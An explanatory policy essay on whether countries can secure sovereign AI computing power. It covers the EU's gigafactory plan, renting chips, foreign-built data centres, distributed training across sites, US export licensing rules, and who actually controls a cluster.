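European countries shared the cost of Ariane because none of them wanted to pay for a large launcher alone, and the EU is trying something similar with computing. In November 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said Europe planned to build seven AI "gigafactories", or very large computing centres, for about €30 billion. Companies are supposed to provide most of the money.

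At the American cost per chip, €30 billion would buy somewhat more than a million H100-equivalents, about as many as xAI has in Colossus 2. Each of the seven centres would have 150,000 to 200,000 and could repeat Grok 4's training run in three to five months if it did nothing else. That probably won't happen, because start-ups, universities and industrial companies are all meant to use the centres. Unlike Ariane's sponsors, who agreed on one rocket, Europe has not chosen one developer to train one model. Without that choice, the gigafactories are likely to produce many models below the frontier.

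Europe could afford to go further. OpenAI's computing budget for 2026, about $50 billion, is more than a fifth of the EU's annual budget but about 0.25% of its members' combined GDP. It would be harder for governments to agree on who hosts the cluster, who runs the project and who may use the result.

Renting chips avoids the cost of building a data center. The rent for a training run the size of Grok 4's would be about $940 million, which many governments could pay once. The UAE trained Falcon 180B on rented chips, and the November rule doesn't stop a French or Korean company from renting as many as it likes. But the largest owners of chips also develop their own models or have close ties to companies that do, so they may not have 100,000 chips to spare for a competitor when supply is tight.

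A country can also invite foreign companies to build data centres. Malaysia had about 100 megawatts of data centre capacity in 2023 and was on course for 3.5 gigawatts by 2027, according to CSIS. In Abu Dhabi, G42 is building the first gigawatt of a planned five-gigawatt campus for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. Such projects bring investment and some technical jobs, but the host gets only the computing power specified in the contract. Under the terms reported in May 2025, the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, but about four-fifths would go to American companies.

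The November rule makes this kind of arrangement more likely in the five countries where chips now need a licence. Microsoft can still build in Brazil without a licence, but a Brazilian company needs one. This gives local companies a reason to rent from American ones instead of building for themselves.

### Could several countries train one model together?

Countries that can't agree on a host might each contribute a data centre and train a single model across all of them. In the simplest method, every site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different text. After each step, the sites exchange their proposed changes to the parameters and apply the average, so all the copies stay identical.

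The exchange is the difficulty. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, every site has to send about two terabytes. Over a link of 100 gigabits a second this takes

2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 160 seconds.

If sites exchange updates after every 20-second training step, and each exchange takes 160 seconds, the chips spend most of their time waiting. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers described DiLoCo, a method in which each site takes hundreds of steps on its own before exchanging updates. With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites would compute for 10,000 seconds and then wait for 160, which is less than 2 per cent of their time. In small experiments, the resulting models were about as good as those trained in the ordinary way.

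In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect ran the largest public test of training a model across continents, but it was still small. It trained a model with 10 billion parameters on up to 112 H100 chips spread over three continents, using about one eight-thousandth of Grok 4's training compute. Large companies have done much larger training runs across sites they own, connected by fast private links. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023, and Epoch AI has outlined how a ten-gigawatt run could be spread over about two dozen American sites.

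Distributed training can probably remove the need to find enough electricity in one place, and it would let each government keep its chips at home, but it doesn't reduce the number of chips needed. It also makes the weights harder to protect. In the simplest arrangement, every site holds a full copy, so a thief needs to break into only the least secure site, and a member that left the project could take its copy with it.

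### Who controls a cluster?

Several parties have power over a data centre, although governments often describe the ones on their territory as "sovereign". The host government can tax it, inspect it or cut off its electricity. The owner decides who gets to use the chips. The cloud operator runs the software and can lock a customer out, and an American operator has to obey American courts and sanctions wherever its machines are. Nvidia supplies spare parts and newer chips, but only if the United States allows the exports.

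The November rule increases American power over chips already installed, because BIS treats switching them to a prohibited use as a new transfer, even if the chips never move and the operator had no part in importing them, according to WilmerHale. The United States can also require a licence for a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Brazil, because the new rule kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster.

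After an embargo, a French or Korean cluster owned and operated by domestic companies would keep working for years, and engineers could finish the model they were training. The country would then fall behind as its hardware aged. This would happen much faster than it would to a country under a satellite embargo that already had satellites in orbit. South Korea has some protection because Nvidia depends on its memory makers, and the Netherlands has some through ASML. India and the UAE supply nothing as hard to replace.

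Foreign ownership can matter even when the skill is local. Much of Google DeepMind's staff works in London, and Britain probably has more people who know how to train a frontier model than any other country outside the United States and China. But Google owns the company, the chips and the Gemini models, and it could move the work to another country. If the British government wanted its own frontier model, it would have to hire some of these people and provide them with a computing cluster.

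The UAE is furthest from independent control, although it has spent the most to get chips. In July 2026 the United States moved it into a more favoured group of countries but still required licences for advanced chips, except for Emirati government agencies and eight American companies. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* reports that G42 and its cloud subsidiary, Core42, are also exempt, but only for 270 days. They must then become "U.S. companies" or apply for a new approval. The deadline is 6 April 2027, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder*.
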